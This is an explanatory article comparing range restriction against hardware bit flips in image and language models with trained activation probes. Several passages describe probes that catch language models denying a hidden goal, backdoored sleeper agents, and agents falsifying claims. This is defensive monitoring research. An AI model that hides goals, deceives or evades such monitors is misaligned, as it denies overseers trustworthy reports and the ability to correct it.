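# Whether Range Checks and Probes on Neural Network Activations Are Converging

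## Activations, hardware faults and the two kinds of monitor

Activation monitoring means reading the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it runs, to judge whether something has gone wrong. Reliability engineers use it to catch hardware faults. A stray particle can flip a bit in a chip and make one internal number so large that a car's vision network misses a stop sign. To prevent this, engineers record the normal range of the internal numbers, then clip or flag any value outside it. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal numbers represent, are concerned with behaviour. They look for language models that give deceptive answers, carry a hidden trigger or help someone break into a computer. To do so, they train small classifiers, called probes, on the same kind of numbers.

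Range checks and probes are superficially similar. Both need little extra computation, since the network already computes the activations, and both end by comparing a value with a threshold. It is harder to say whether they are becoming one technique, partly because "converging" can mean several things.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, and passes the resulting numbers to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, while the resulting numbers change with every input. An activation is one of these resulting numbers, or a whole vector of them.

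Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream, written h. A layer computes something from the current vector and adds its output back in:

h after the layer = h before the layer + the layer's output

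At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so researchers usually attach probes there.

### A flipped bit, a strange input, a learned behaviour

Computers store an activation as a string of bits. In float16, a common 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent (a power of two) and ten hold the digits. If an activation is 0.5, flipping its last digit bit changes it to about 0.5005, which makes no practical difference, but flipping its top exponent bit changes it to 32,768.

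Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into three language models on thirteen tasks. Most flips had little effect, and the worst drop on any task, averaged over the three models, was about five percentage points. Flips in the top exponent bit were the exception. On a set of yes-or-no questions, they cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model from 84% to 62.79%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. Errors in the early and middle layers tended to fade as later layers processed them, and the last three or four blocks of layers were the most fragile.

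A bit flip can hit an activation or a weight. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) calls these *neuron faults* and *weight faults*. The next input overwrites a bad activation, but a bad weight keeps distorting results until the system reloads it. Engineers call a transient fault of either kind a soft error. If it changes the network's output and nothing reports an error, the result is silent data corruption (SDC).

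*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of memory faults and of noisy, blurred and low-contrast images on vision networks. Among the cases that corrupted the output, memory faults typically raised a few activations a lot, whereas degraded images shifted many activations slightly. A check against a recorded maximum is well suited to detecting the first pattern but can easily miss the second.

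Learned misbehaviour needn't produce either pattern. Every bit is correct, the input may be ordinary, and the activations are the ones that training produced. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, describes two language models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Earlier training gave the goal to only one of them, so its denial is false and the other model's is true. No reader could distinguish the two denials by their text. A probe on the activations caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. The activations therefore differ in some way, but it doesn't follow that any single value has left its usual range.

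### The same three numbers under both monitors

Suppose a layer outputs three numbers. Engineers run the network on reference data, which they assume is normal, and record that the first number stays between 0 and 2, the second between −1 and 1, and the third between 0 and 3. Those bounds form a box, which is a simple activation envelope, the region treated as normal because the activations from the reference data fell inside it.

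A new input produces h = (0.5, 0.9, 1.5). Each number is between its own minimum and maximum, so the range check raises no alarm.

A probe works on the same vector differently. Say its training on labelled true and deceptive statements has produced the weights (−1, 2, 1) and a threshold of 2. The score is a weighted sum:

(−1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.9) + (1 × 1.5) = 2.8

That is above 2, so the probe flags the statement as deceptive. Then let a fault flip the top exponent bit of the first number:

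| Activation vector | Range check | Probe (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input: (0.5, 0.2, 1.0) | inside, no alarm | 0.9, no alarm |
| Deceptive statement: (0.5, 0.9, 1.5) | inside, no alarm | 2.8, alarm |
| Same statement, one flipped bit: (32,768, 0.9, 1.5) | outside, alarm | −32,764.7, no alarm |

The flipped bit triggers the range check. It also drives the probe's score far to the harmless side, because the first weight is negative. If that weight were positive, the probe would have fired too, but only by luck. Range restriction, which replaces out-of-bound values as well as detecting them, would replace 32,768 with 2. The probe's score would then be 1.3, which is still a miss.

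These numbers were chosen to make the monitors disagree, but real cases can trip both or neither. If the same bit flips in an activation of 3, the result is about 0.00003, which is inside the box. *DeepDyve* (2020) describes a basic range check that records one minimum and maximum for a whole layer's output, and its test results were discouraging. In every failure that hardware faults caused in the test, the largest activation stayed within the normal boundary.

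Real probes also have more parts than the toy one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, whose work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models, write the basic linear probe as an average over the n tokens of a prompt:

score = σ( (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ + b )

Here xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, w is the vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Many recent probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built at the AI company Reflection AI, that has about 350,000 trainable parameters and carries forward a memory of earlier tokens.

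### A common template

Both monitors fit one template: a score computed from activations, data that set the threshold, a decision, and an action. For the range check, let lᵢ and uᵢ be the recorded minimum and maximum of the i-th number. Its score can be the largest overshoot past any bound:

s(h) = the largest of all the values lᵢ − hᵢ and hᵢ − uᵢ

A positive score means that at least one number is outside its bounds. The deceptive statement above scores −0.1 because its second number is 0.1 below its upper bound. The vector with the flipped bit scores 32,766.

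| | Range check | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Score | largest overshoot past a bound | weighted sum, or the output of a small network |
| Data | normal inputs, for the bounds | labelled examples, for the weights; held-out examples, for the threshold |
| Decision | is the overshoot above 0? | is the score above the threshold? |
| Action | clip the value, raise a flag or recompute | raise a flag, stop the reply or call a larger classifier |

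*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that implements this template. It reads activations from a running language model, passes them to a user's scoring function, and then continues, flags or aborts the request. One example measures the length of the residual-stream vector and aborts at 500 or more, which requires no training. Another is a linear toxicity probe trained on 1,400 labelled comments. With a threshold of 0.5, it scored a compliment about a recipe at 0.025 and let the reply proceed, then scored an insult at 0.991 and stopped the reply after one token. Khatri calls both functions probes, but the narrower usage, in which only the second is a probe, preserves the important distinction between a trained classifier and an untrained check.

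The two kinds of monitor differ in the data they need, and a range check needs only normal inputs. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a range-restriction method for image networks that takes its bounds from ordinary training data and needs no examples of faults. In one network, fault-free values exceeded the bounds in only 5 of 50,000 cases on new images.

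A probe needs labelled examples, often a great many. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million chunks of recorded AI agent sessions, labelled by another language model. The examples needn't exactly match what the probe is meant to find. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* used generic contrasting pairs of text, with no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, and its probes still predicted when a backdoored model would misbehave.

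The distinction between the two is less clear when it comes to thresholds. Alfano and colleagues needed harmful examples to train their probe, but they set its alarm threshold on benign sessions so that it would flag at most 5% of them. Geissler and colleagues did roughly the reverse, recording minimum and maximum values on fault-free images and then training a decision tree on labelled faults to interpret values outside those bounds.

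A box also differs from a linear probe in that it depends on the choice of axes, because it bounds each number separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation would change the recorded minimums and maximums, but a linear probe would give the same scores as before if its weights were rotated along with the space.

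### Precision, recall, false positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are bad (faulty or deceptive, say) and 9,900 are normal. It flags 80 of the bad inputs and 198 of the normal ones.

- Recall is the share of bad inputs that the monitor flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags: 198 / 9,900 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are bad: 80 / 278, or about 29%.

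Precision depends heavily on how rare the bad inputs are. If the same 100 bad inputs were among a million, with recall and the false positive rate unchanged, the monitor would raise 19,998 false alarms and find 80 real cases, so precision would fall to 0.4%. Hardware faults and serious misuse are both rare, so both fields face this problem.

All three figures describe a single threshold, whereas AUROC describes the ranking across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, and random guessing gives 0.5. The 10,000 inputs above form 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs. If the bad input has the higher score in 940,500 of them, AUROC is 0.95. The counts at one threshold guarantee the right order only for the 80 × 9,702 pairs in which the bad input is flagged and the normal one is not, so this monitor's AUROC could be anywhere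 from 0.784 to 0.996.

A monitor with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many bad runs when few false positives are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsified claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad runs at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. These two detection rates matter most for a monitor that has to run on live traffic.

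Hardware researchers also report false alarm rates and recall. *TrainSDC* (2026), on silent corruption during language model training, reports one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps, a rate of 0.061%. For one of its two models, recall was 43% when a fault corrupted 10 numbers and 86% when it corrupted 100,000. The 0.061% is not directly comparable with the 5% of Alfano and colleagues, because that 5% is a share of deliberately difficult benign sessions rather than training steps, and the two monitors detect different things.

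### What "converging" could mean

Whether range checks and probes are converging is at least four separate questions, and the answers may differ. For example, two monitors could run in the same software and still catch entirely different events.

1. Do range checks and probes share a mathematical form? Fitting one loose template is a low bar. The stricter test is whether one is a special case of the other, or whether both belong to some family of scores narrow enough to be informative.
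2. Are researchers calibrating them on the same kind of data? That means asking, for each method, whether normal inputs are enough or whether somebody has to supply labelled examples of the fault or behaviour.
3. Do they detect the same things? Only tests of both monitors on the same network, against the same bit flips, strange inputs and learned misbehaviour, can settle this.
4. Do their researchers and tools draw on each other? The evidence here would be citations, shared code, and experiments in which one field uses the other's method as a baseline.

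## Range restriction against bit flips in image networks

Engineers developed range restriction for image networks between 2017 and 2021, mostly with self-driving cars in mind. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 allows a car's main chip at most ten failures from soft errors per billion hours. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, estimated that an unprotected accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks, could exceed that limit by orders of magnitude. The traditional remedy is to run the computation two or three times and compare the results, which takes a lot of extra hardware and energy. A range check takes far less of both, and it can work because only a few bits do serious damage when they flip.

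### Why a few bits do most of the damage

The 32-bit floating-point format, float32, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Together they represent

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the value becomes 2^127. Flipping the top fraction bit instead adds one half to the fraction, so the value becomes 0.75.

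| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result | Range check with bounds 0 and 45 |
|---|---|---|
| top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | outside |
| second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 | inside |
| lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | inside |
| top fraction bit | 0.75 | inside |
| sign bit | −0.5 | outside |

Only the first of the 32 possible flips produces a number above 1. The range check misses most of the others, but the network usually tolerates errors that small. The lower bound is 0 because many image networks pass each layer's output through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0.

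Li and colleagues injected 3,000 random faults into each type of storage element in a simulated accelerator running four image networks. In the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the network's top answer. Flips from 0 to 1 were worse than flips from 1 to 0, because correct activations cluster around zero and changing an exponent bit to 1 moves them away from zero.

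They also recorded the range of fault-free values in each layer. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the values ranged from about −692 to 663 in the first layer and from −5.5 to 15.8 in the last. With 16-bit floats, 80% of the erroneous values that led to silent data corruption (SDC) were outside their layer's range, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones. This difference is the main empirical reason to expect a range check to work.

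The danger of a bit flip also depends on the number stored. Flipping the second exponent bit makes 0.5 almost zero but turns 3 into about 5.5 × 10^19. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) found that one flip in a small image network had no visible effect on accuracy for some activation values but caused a steep drop for others. By grouping values that respond similarly to a flip, they estimated the network's failure rates from 34,934 injected faults, instead of the more than nine million required for an exhaustive test.

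### The monotonicity argument

A large error at one activation could still fade before it reaches the output, but *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect it to do more damage than a small error in the same place. The argument relies on monotonicity. A function is monotonic if its output never switches between rising and falling as its input grows, and most steps in an image network have this property.

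- Convolution and matrix multiplication multiply an error by a fixed weight w, so a larger error x₁ and a smaller one x₂ satisfy |x₁w| ≥ |x₂w|.
- ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), never falls as x rises.
- Pooling takes the maximum or the average of a group of values, and neither can fall when one of those values rises.
- Batch normalisation rescales activations, and once training is over it is just a straight line, wx + b.

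Let EP(x) be the change in the network's output caused by an error of size x at some activation. If every step on the way is monotonic, then for two errors x and y with the same sign,

|EP(x)| ≥ |EP(y)| whenever |x| > |y|

Clamping a faulty value to a bound turns a large error into a smaller one. If a large error leaves the answer unchanged, a smaller one in the same place should too, so clamping makes a wrong answer less likely.

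Monotonicity only ranks the errors, however, and doesn't guarantee that the network can tolerate an error within the normal range. That tolerance has to be tested separately, and it doesn't always hold. Li and colleagues found an exception in ConvNet, the smallest of their four networks, where even small changes could reorder the ten possible answers.

The ranking itself has exceptions as well. An error can reach the output along two paths and partly cancel itself. *BinFI* gives the example

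EP(x) = 100 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

Here an error of 0.9 changes the output by 0.9, but an error of 1.01 changes it by only 0.01. Residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output, can behave like this, so the paper calls them approximately monotonic. Local response normalisation, an older method that scales each value by its neighbours, isn't monotonic at all.

The *BinFI* method assumes monotonicity, meaning that larger errors do at least as much harm as smaller ones. It runs a binary search over the bits of each value, and if flipping the middle bit does no harm, it skips the lower ones. In tests on four networks for driving and image recognition, the search found 99.56% of the bits whose corruption would change the output, and 99.63% of the bits it flagged were critical. It took about a fifth as long as testing every bit. The assumption held up well in these tests,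 since the search would have missed many more critical bits if large errors were often less harmful than small ones.

### How Ranger works

Li and colleagues first used the recorded ranges to raise an alarm. Their retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025), describes a detector that widens each layer's range by 10%, to allow for unseen inputs, and flags anything outside it. It caught 92.5% of the faults that caused SDC, averaged over three networks and three floating-point formats. They also report 90.2% precision, but they divide by all injected faults instead of all alarms, as precision usually requires.

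If a detector only raises an alarm, the car has to run the network again to get a correct answer, and it may not have time. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 33 milliseconds per camera frame for safe driving, and an object detector released in 2020 already needed 25.5 milliseconds. They also put the false positive rate of the earlier fault detector at over 30%. Ranger, their 2020 method, therefore repairs the out-of-range value and lets the network continue. Setting it up takes three steps.

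1. Engineers run the fault-free network on a random 20% of its training data. They record the smallest and largest output of each activation function, the nonlinear step (such as ReLU) that follows a layer's weighted sums. For VGG16, a large image classifier, this took 186,056 images and about an hour. Functions with built-in limits, such as tanh, which always stays between −1 and 1, need no profiling.
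2. A script attaches the bounds to each activation function and to any pooling or reshaping step directly after it. Those steps can't produce a value larger than the ones they receive, so the same bounds apply. Where the network joins two outputs, the script takes the lower of the two minimums and the higher of the two maximums.
3. While the network runs, the added operations clamp every value x to its bounds, T_low and T_up:

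clamp(x) = T_up if x > T_up; T_low if x < T_low; x otherwise

The second step matters because it limits errors that arise between ReLUs. Suppose one ReLU has an upper bound of 10, the next has a bound of 1,000, and a fault in the pooling step between them changes a 2 into 1,026. If Ranger protected only the ReLUs, the error would spread through a convolution and produce a whole vector of values clamped to 1,000. Because the pooling step inherits the first ReLU's bound, Ranger cuts the faulty value to 10 before the convolution.

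The repaired value is usually still wrong, but it's often close enough. In one test on a steering network, a fault changed the output from 156.58° to −46.47°. With Ranger in place, the network produced 156.91°.

### What Ranger achieved

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers and two steering networks: Dave, designed by Nvidia, and one designed by the driving company Comma.ai. They flipped random bits in the outputs of the networks' operations and counted how often the final answer went wrong. They counted a classifier's answer as wrong if the label changed, and a steering network's if the angle deviated by more than a threshold, using four thresholds from 15 to 120 degrees.

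| Test | SDC rate without Ranger | SDC rate with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, one flip | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Two steering networks, one flip | 23.76% | 2.49% |
| All eight networks, 16-bit numbers, one flip | 15.11% | 0.93% |
| Two of the classifiers, two to five flips | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| Two steering networks, two to five flips | 58.38% | 6.97% |

The high starting rates are partly due to the number format. Chen and colleagues used fixed-point numbers, in which each bit has a constant place value. In the 32-bit version that *BinFI* used, 21 bits hold the whole-number part. Flipping any of the top 15 of those bits in 0.5 gives a result above 45, while in float32 only one flip can do that. Li and colleagues had already found that 7.19% of faults in AlexNet caused SDC in this fixed-point format, compared with 0.38% in float32. A floating-point network has fewer harmful flips for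 Ranger to repair, so the drop from 14.92% to 0.44% isn't necessarily typical.

Ranger's benefit also differed greatly between the two steering networks. It cut the Comma.ai model's SDC rate from 24.98% to 0.49%, but Dave's only from 20.42% to 7.35%. (The simple averages of these rates, 22.70% and 3.92%, don't match the combined figures in the table.) Dave computes its angle in radians with an arctangent, which can turn a small error into a large change of direction. A version retrained to output degrees did better.

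Clamping did not reduce any of the eight networks' accuracy on normal inputs, and one classifier, SqueezeNet, gained 0.004 percentage points. Values in fault-free runs rarely fell outside the bounds. Ranger increased the number of arithmetic operations by 0.53% on average. Measured running time rose by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

Tighter bounds catch more faults but also alter more fault-free values. On the retrained Dave model, Chen and colleagues lowered the bound from the maximum profiled value to the 99.9th percentile. The share of faults causing deviations of more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%, but the average steering error in fault-free driving rose from 2.651 to 2.883 degrees. With the 99th percentile, it reached 4.077 degrees. The right setting depends on how often faults occur, because the bound applies to every frame, including those without faults.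 The choice of percentile also matters for monitors based on quantiles.

### Zeroing and tuned thresholds

Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, had already proposed a harsher repair, which sets a suspicious value to zero. For a layer with threshold T, it is

zero(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T; 0 otherwise

They studied faults in the memory that holds a network's weights. Such a fault can corrupt many activations at once. They injected random bit flips into the weights of AlexNet, which had 72.8% accuracy on a set of small images without faults. At a fault rate of 5 × 10^−7, or about one flipped bit in two million, average accuracy fell to 51.16% without protection and 69.36% with zeroing. Some runs were much worse than average. At a tenth of that fault rate, accuracy in the worst unprotected run was 13.66%, while the worst protected run stayed close to the fault-free figure.

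FT-ClipAct also chooses its thresholds differently from Ranger. It starts from the largest activation recorded on normal images, then injects faults and searches for the threshold that gives the best accuracy across a range of fault rates. The best threshold was always below the recorded maximum. This search requires examples of the faults FT-ClipAct guards against, just as training a probe requires examples of what it should detect. Engineers can easily generate as many bit flips as they need.

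Chen and colleagues also tried zeroing. Of 50,000 fault-free VGG16 inputs, five had produced activations that exceeded Ranger's bounds. When the excess values were set to zero, the network misclassified three of the five. The sample is very small, but the result makes sense, because zeroing is a good repair for a corrupt value but not for a rare, genuine response to the image.

### The range check as a detector

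Ranger restricts any out-of-bound value, whether or not a fault caused it, but a detector has to distinguish the values caused by faults from the rest. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Florian Geissler and colleagues at Intel and the University of British Columbia measured how closely out-of-bound activations correspond to wrong answers. They used three classifiers in float32, took the bounds from 143,000 training images, and injected one random bit flip per test image. The upper bounds were between 1 and 45 across the layers of ResNet-50, and as high as 360 in VGG-16.

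They counted an alarm as correct if the fault caused SDC and as a false positive if the fault left the answer unchanged.

| Network | Weight faults: precision | Weight faults: recall | Neuron faults: precision | Neuron faults: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| AlexNet | 1.00 | 0.989 | 0.91 | 0.994 |

Recall is close to perfect throughout, but precision is lower for neuron faults, which alter activations directly, than for weight faults. This is because trained weights lie close to zero, so their top exponent bit is always 0 and the next three are almost always 1. Only a flip of the top bit can make such a weight huge, and that usually makes the network's answer wrong. Such flips caused more than 99% of the SDCs from weight faults in all three networks.

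Activations vary more and depend on the image. Many are large enough that a flip in a lower exponent bit pushes them past the bound without making them extremely large. The check then raises an alarm, but the network often still classifies the image correctly. This variation also explains why flips in the top exponent bit caused only 40% of the SDCs from neuron faults in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet.

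These precision figures leave out false alarms on fault-free images. Every image in the test had a fault, and the researchers had checked that no fault-free image went out of bounds. In a real system, nearly every image is fault-free. About 2% of the neuron faults in VGG-16 pushed a value out of bounds, while Ranger's VGG16 exceeded its bounds on 0.01% of normal inputs. If both rates held in one system, a fault would have to strike one image in 200 for real alarms to be as common as false ones. Soft errors are much rarer than that, so most alarms would be false. This is a strong argument for a repair that does little harm when there is no fault.

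### Five ways to repair a value

Geissler and colleagues also compared clamping and zeroing with three new repairs. One of them, Backflip, tries to work out what the value was before the flip. Flipping the top exponent bit of a float32 number from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 2^128, and flipping the next one multiplies it by 2^64. A value above T_up × 2^64 must therefore come from the top bit, and the original must have been between 0 and 2. The rule is

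- 0 if x is above T_up × 2^64
- 2 if x is between 2 × T_up and T_up × 2^64
- T_up if x is between T_up and 2 × T_up
- T_low if x is below T_low

With a bound of 45, the first limit is about 8.3 × 10^20. The bit flip in the opening example changed 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38, which is far above this limit, so Backflip replaces it with 0. Clamping would replace it with 45, which is much further from the original 0.5.

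The other two repairs use the feature map, the grid of activations that one filter of a convolutional layer produces from an image. FmapRescale shrinks the out-of-bound values in a map while preserving their relative sizes. FmapAvg replaces each out-of-bound value with the average of the values at the same position in the layer's undamaged maps.

For this comparison, the researchers injected one or ten faults per image, only in the sign and exponent bits. In unprotected networks, ten weight faults led to silent data corruption (SDC) at least half the time.

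| Repair | Replacement | Result for weight faults | Result for neuron faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping, as in Ranger | nearest bound | weakest of the five | good, except in AlexNet |
| Zeroing, as in FT-ClipAct | 0 | SDC rate about 1% or less | SDC rate below 0.5% |
| Backflip | estimate of the original | SDC rate about 1% or less | SDC rate below 0.5% |
| FmapRescale | value scaled into the range | better than clamping | weakest of the five |
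| FmapAvg | average of undamaged maps | SDC rate about 1% or less | weaker with ten faults |

The best methods cut silent data corruption (SDC) by a factor of more than 50 for weight faults and more than 38 for neuron faults. Clamping probably does poorly against weight faults because one bad weight can push much of a feature map out of bounds. Zeroing removes the resulting patch of activations, but clamping leaves it at the maximum, so it may act as a strong feature in later layers.

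This doesn't contradict the VGG16 result of Chen and colleagues, because they zeroed genuine activations, while Geissler and colleagues had made sure that only faults could trigger the repair. Zeroing is better if the reference data cover normal use well enough that an out-of-bound value is almost certainly a fault; otherwise, clamping is safer.

Preventing errors matters most when the errors are dangerous. Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images and counted dangerous confusions, such as a pedestrian classified as background, for a risk formula in the safety case. All five repairs reduced dangerous confusions by at least roughly the same proportion as errors overall. The most common dangerous confusion from weight faults was a pedestrian classified as a car, and zeroing or Backflip prevented more than 99% of those cases.

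### Limits of the fault model

These results depend on which faults the researchers injected. Ranger's main tests flip one random bit per run in the arithmetic units, on the assumption that error-correcting codes protect the memory. They leave out the network's last layer, where clamping doesn't help. They used only ten inputs per network, all of which the network had classified or steered correctly without faults. The tests with several flips scattered them at random, but one physical event can corrupt neighbouring bits or a run of related values, and an attacker would choose which bits to flip. Single random flips remain common, and Bires and colleagues used them in 2026, noting that a realistic model of correlated faults requires detailed knowledge of the hardware.

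At higher fault rates, a bound shared by a whole layer can be too loose. If one neuron reaches 45 on normal images and another never exceeds 2, a fault can raise the second to 45 unnoticed. *FitAct* (2021) uses finer-grained bounds instead. In its tests on VGG16 with small images, Ranger lost substantial accuracy at fault rates above 10^−7 and FT-ClipAct above 10^−6, while FitAct kept accuracy acceptable at 10^−5. Finer bounds still can't catch faults that keep values within the normal range. This is a particular problem in quantised networks, whose number formats have little room for extreme values.

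The original experiments also used convolutional networks, in which ReLU and pooling layers are obvious places to apply a bound. Transformers are structured differently. *Global Clipper* (2024), on object detection, found that existing range restriction methods were inadequate for transformer-based vision models and proposed additional restriction layers for them.

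## Range restriction in large language models

Range restriction suits image networks because they have ReLU and pooling layers, their normal values stay fairly small, and their training images resemble normal use. Language models lack all three advantages. Their transformer blocks have an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both consist mostly of linear layers, which are matrix multiplications whose outputs have no natural limit. Some normal activations are huge, and no dataset represents everything that users might type. The residual stream also carries errors to later layers.

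### Large normal values and the residual stream

In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduce a range-restriction method for language models. In a fault-free run of the chat model Vicuna-7B, they found an MLP layer whose outputs were mostly close to zero, with a few in the thousands. The layer's bounds have to allow those large values, so they are loose for the rest. Their conference slides include an example of a bit flip that changes a float16 value from 0.01673 to 1,096. This layer's bounds would allow 1,096, although most layers' bounds would exclude it.

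An extreme value tends to stay in the residual stream, so an erroneous 30,000 in one layer's output reaches every later layer. Replacing that value with 0 does much less harm, because the running vector h still holds everything from earlier layers.

Extreme values also interfere with normalisation, a step that rescales the vector before each attention or MLP part. In Llama models it divides each number by the vector's typical size:

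normalised hᵢ = hᵢ / √(average of all hⱼ²)

Suppose h has 4,096 numbers, each about 1 in size, so the divisor is about 1. If a bit flip turns one of them into 32,768, the divisor rises to about 512 and the other 4,095 numbers shrink to about 0.002, which almost erases them from the next layer's input. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the layers feeding into a normalisation were much more sensitive to errors than the others, and attributed this to the same effect.

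*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with an image network by flipping random bits in their weights and activations. The image classifier ResNet-50 kept its accuracy at a rate of one flipped bit per billion. At the same rate, Llama-3.1-8B fell to chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy slipped even at a tenth of that rate. Ko and colleagues suggest that attention spreads a corrupted value to other tokens while the residual stream preserves it. Model size may explain part of the gap, though, since the same rate flips more weights in a larger model.

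### Bounds from the wrong dataset

Ranger's bounds came from a fifth of the training data. For a language model, the equivalent data may be unavailable or may not match what users ask. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch on OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, using SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. They took bounds from collections of chatbot prompts, tweets, programming problems and translated sentences, rather than from the 26,000 SQuAD inputs that would have matched. They then ran the protected model, without injecting faults, on 50 questions it had answered correctly without protection.

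The mismatched bounds clipped normal activations, which cut the share of correct answers by 1.09% to 1.81%. A single bit flip corrupted the unprotected model's answer in 0.92% to 3.03% of runs, but that rate applies only to runs with a fault, while the loss from clipping applies to every run. If a fault hits one run in a million, the unprotected model would lose at most about 0.03 correct answers per million runs, and the mismatched bounds would lose 11,000 to 18,000. The reported losses from clipping can't be simple counts over the 50 questions, since one wrong answer would already be 2%. Their exact size is therefore uncertain, but even a far smaller loss would make this protection worse than none.

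Profiling the right dataset is also slow. Profiling 20% of the training data took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, depending on the model and dataset, and up to 36.7 hours on the newer H100. By comparison, Ranger's profiling of VGG16 took about an hour.

### Which layers FT2 protects

Sun and colleagues first looked for layers they could leave unprotected, because checking all of them would nearly double the overhead. They injected faults into every linear layer of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, while leaving one type of layer unprotected at a time. The SDC rate was 0.29% to 0.38% when the unprotected layer was the query, key or first MLP layer, and 0.75% to 1.82% when it was the value, attention output or last MLP layer.

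They used this to derive the rule that a layer is critical if no scaling operation or activation function comes between it and the next linear layer. Query and key outputs go into the attention scores, which the model scales down, and the MLP's first layer feeds an activation function. Both steps can shrink an extreme value before it spreads. The value, attention output and last MLP layers have no such step after them, so they are critical. Engineers can apply the rule using only the model's architecture, without repeating the fault injections for each new model.

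The typical size of a layer's values also matters. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit of a number between 1 and 2 in size produces NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. The same flip makes a smaller number very large. Query, key and first MLP layers have many values between 1 and 2, so their faults often produce NaN, which software can easily detect and replace with 0. Values in the critical layers are mostly smaller than 1, so their faults tend to produce extreme values, which the residual stream carries onward.

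Other fault-injection studies only partly agree on which layers are fragile. In Llama-style models, the MLP has "up" and "gate" layers, which expand the vector, and a "down" layer, which shrinks it back.

| Layer | Sun and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | not critical | moderately resilient | resilient |
| Value | critical | moderately resilient | resilient |
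| Attention output | critical | chosen for protection | sensitive |
| MLP up | critical | most resilient | resilient |
| MLP gate | not critical | most resilient | resilient |
| MLP down | critical | most fragile | sensitive |

All three papers single out the attention output and down layers, but they give different reasons. Huang and colleagues argue that expanding a vector dilutes an error and shrinking it concentrates the error, while Xie and colleagues point to normalisation. Their tests also differ, as Huang and colleagues compared layers only in the last block, and Xie and colleagues used 8-bit integers for the inputs to each multiplication. Because the papers agree despite these differences, the case for protecting these layers is stronger than the case for protecting the value and up layers.

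### Bounds from the first token

FT2 avoids offline profiling by taking its bounds from the request it is protecting. A language model processes the whole prompt to generate its first token, then generates each later token from the same prompt plus the tokens so far. Because these inputs overlap, Sun and colleagues expected activations to have similar ranges for the first token and later ones. The method has four steps.

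1. Apply the rule above to find the model's critical layers.
2. While the model generates the first token, record the smallest and largest output of each critical layer, and replace any NaN with 0.
3. Double both bounds.
4. For every later token, clamp the critical layers' outputs to the doubled bounds and replace any NaN with 0.

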